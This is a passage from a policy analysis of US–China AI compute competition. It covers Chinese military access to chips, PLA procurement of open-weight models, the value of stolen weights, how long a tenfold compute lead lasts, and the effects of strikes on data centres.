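Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a messy mix of the two. Under strict enforcement, the success of Chinese factories matters more by 2030 than any provision of the rule.

### How China could direct chips to its armed forces

China's government has more direct control over computing than the US government does. State-owned telecoms companies run many of the country's largest data centres. A national programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing links computing sites in the energy-rich west to users in the east. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes the programme's goal of 300 exaFLOPS (300 billion billion operations a second) of national capacity in 2025. That figure counts 32-bit arithmetic, which AI inference rarely uses, so it doesn't convert reliably into H100-equivalents. The network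 could make it easier to move civilian jobs to other sites and free a whole site for military use.

In a war, China could also requisition private data centres. Its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state take over civilian equipment and premises, with compensation, once it has declared mobilisation. The US Defense Production Act no longer lets the government requisition property. There is no public sign that China has used its law for computing. Like US priority orders, requisitioning would probably raise s much faster than u.

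In peacetime, the Chinese military competes for chips with companies that don't have enough of them. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because domestic demand exceeds supply, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) reports that DeepSeek alone is ordering 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT chips. A government that can influence who gets Huawei's chips could raise the military's share without seizing anything.

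The best recent evidence of how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses AI is a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, which draws on Chinese procurement notices. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) gives the details. In October 2024, the PLA sought Zhipu's models for an office network. In January 2026, it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and in July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees also reported, with "moderate confidence", a channel between Zhipu and a military cyber intelligence unit whose associates had visited the company.

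A procurement notice shows what China's military wanted to buy, and the committees identified no live operation in which it had used DeepSeek. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) goes further than this evidence by describing the military as actively using the models.

The same article mentions the military's interest in running DeepSeek, Qwen and other models on isolated internal networks. These models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The PLA does not need a supplier's continuing consent to use them, and would not lose them in a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run popular models for the public. The PLA could probably use such chips too, but nobody has published a count of the chips on its networks.

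### What stolen and open weights are worth

Ord argues that if progress comes from longer reasoning, stealing a better model becomes a less attractive way for a state to make up for having few chips. In his scenario, training stays at about the level of GPT-5 while developers use 100 times more inference on each task. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay the full cost of running the model, which in this scenario is most of the total. Open weights become less valuable for the same reason.

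If k is 2.7 million tokens per worker-day, a rival with 100,000 H100-equivalents that stole the example state's model could use it to do the work of 1.6 million people. If k were 100 times higher, the rival could do the work of only 16,000.

Ord makes an exception for actors who need only a few hard tasks solved, such as learning how to make a chemical or biological weapon, because they don't have to run the model at scale. Longer reasoning could increase the danger from such actors by bringing more models up to the required level, including models that are easier to steal or free to download. If one hard task takes 100 billion tokens, the rival needs about 2,300 chips for a day to solve it. With 5% of its chips, or 5,000, it could solve two such tasks every day.

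Stealing a leading model would advance China by roughly the six to nine months its own models lag. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, China would get 1.7 to 2.3 times as much work from each chip, the same gain as 7 to 11 months of growth in a chip stock that doubles every nine months. The gain would be far greater for a job that only the stolen model could do, and smaller if the model needed a lot of compute to run or was hard to adapt to Huawei's chips.

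### How long a tenfold lead lasts

If the example state leads with its 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and its rival has 100,000, the rival needs log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings to reach the leader's present level. That takes 23 months if the rival's stock doubles every 7 months, the pace Emberson found for the world. It takes 40 months if the stock doubles every 12 months, a guess for a state that has trouble importing chips.

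The leader's stock will also have grown by then. If it doubles every 9 months and the rival's every 12, the gap widens from 10-fold to 16-fold in two years. The rival would catch up in 23 to 40 months only if the leader's stock stopped growing. A war over Taiwan might nearly stop that growth, but it could also slow the rival if its factories or smugglers depended on foreign parts.

These figures assume that both armed forces get the same share of their country's chips. The table shows the results when the shares differ, with u equal on both sides.

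| Leader's military share | Rival's military share | Leader's military chips | Rival's military chips | Time for the rival to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 50,000 | 5,000 | 23 to 40 months |
| 5% | 20% | 50,000 | 20,000 | 9 to 16 months |
| 5% | 50% | 50,000 | 50,000 | None |
| 20% | 50% | 200,000 | 50,000 | 14 to 24 months |

The military lead disappears if the rival gives its armed forces ten times the share of chips that the leader does. This is possible only while the leader's share is 10% or less, because the rival cannot allocate more than 100% of its chips. If the leader allocates 5% and the rival 50%, the rival has 50,000 chips left for its whole economy and all its research, while the leader has 950,000.

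A difference in u could have the same effect. If the leader can use only 4% of its military chips on its top-secret network and the rival can use 40%, they have equal capacity there despite the tenfold gap in the national totals.

### What the leader can do with more chips

Parrack argues that if the United States had nine times as many chips as China and the models were equal, it could run about nine times as many AI workers. That would be enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else. He adds that the advantage could be larger outside research. Suppose the United States had 9 units of compute and China had 1. If China used half of its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other work and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

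How much extra chips help depends on the job. With 5,000 military chips, the rival in the example could produce 215 billion tokens a day, over ten times Maven's peak, so the leader gains almost nothing from having more chips for the kind of analysis the United States did in Iran. But the most intensive search of 10 billion lines of code takes 155,000 chips for a month. The leader could finish it in about three months with 50,000 chips, while the rival would need two and a half years.

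The rival could search only the tenth of the code that runs the systems it most wants to attack, and it would then also finish in three months. A defender can't narrow its search this way, so Parrack's count of defenders per attacker overstates the leader's safety in cyber operations.

Extra chips also have diminishing returns when many copies of a model work on one problem. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one does research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If weapons design followed the same pattern, a state with ten times as many chips as its rival would design weapons about three times as fast, before any delay for physical tests.

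A rival short of chips could also use more efficient models. Z.AI says that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models of two to three trillion. Distillation is one way to gain efficiency, and *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train systems for defence. But efficiency closes the gap only if the leader doesn't have it too, and Americans can download China's open models and copy the methods. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the rival would have to stay about two years ahead in efficiency to cancel a tenfold shortage of chips, and China is currently behind in models overall.

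The rival might instead attack the leader's data centres. It would have to destroy 90% of the leader's chips to bring the two sides level. The leader could then give half of its surviving 100,000 chips to its armed forces, which would have 50,000, as many as before the attack, although civilian users would have lost almost all their compute. Attacks on the few sites accredited for secret work would do more military damage with fewer missiles.

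Colossus 2, the largest site in the United States, and Horinger, the largest in China, each hold roughly 4% or 5% of the chips located in their country. Losing its largest site would therefore remove about the same fraction of either country's chips, but China would have a harder time replacing them.
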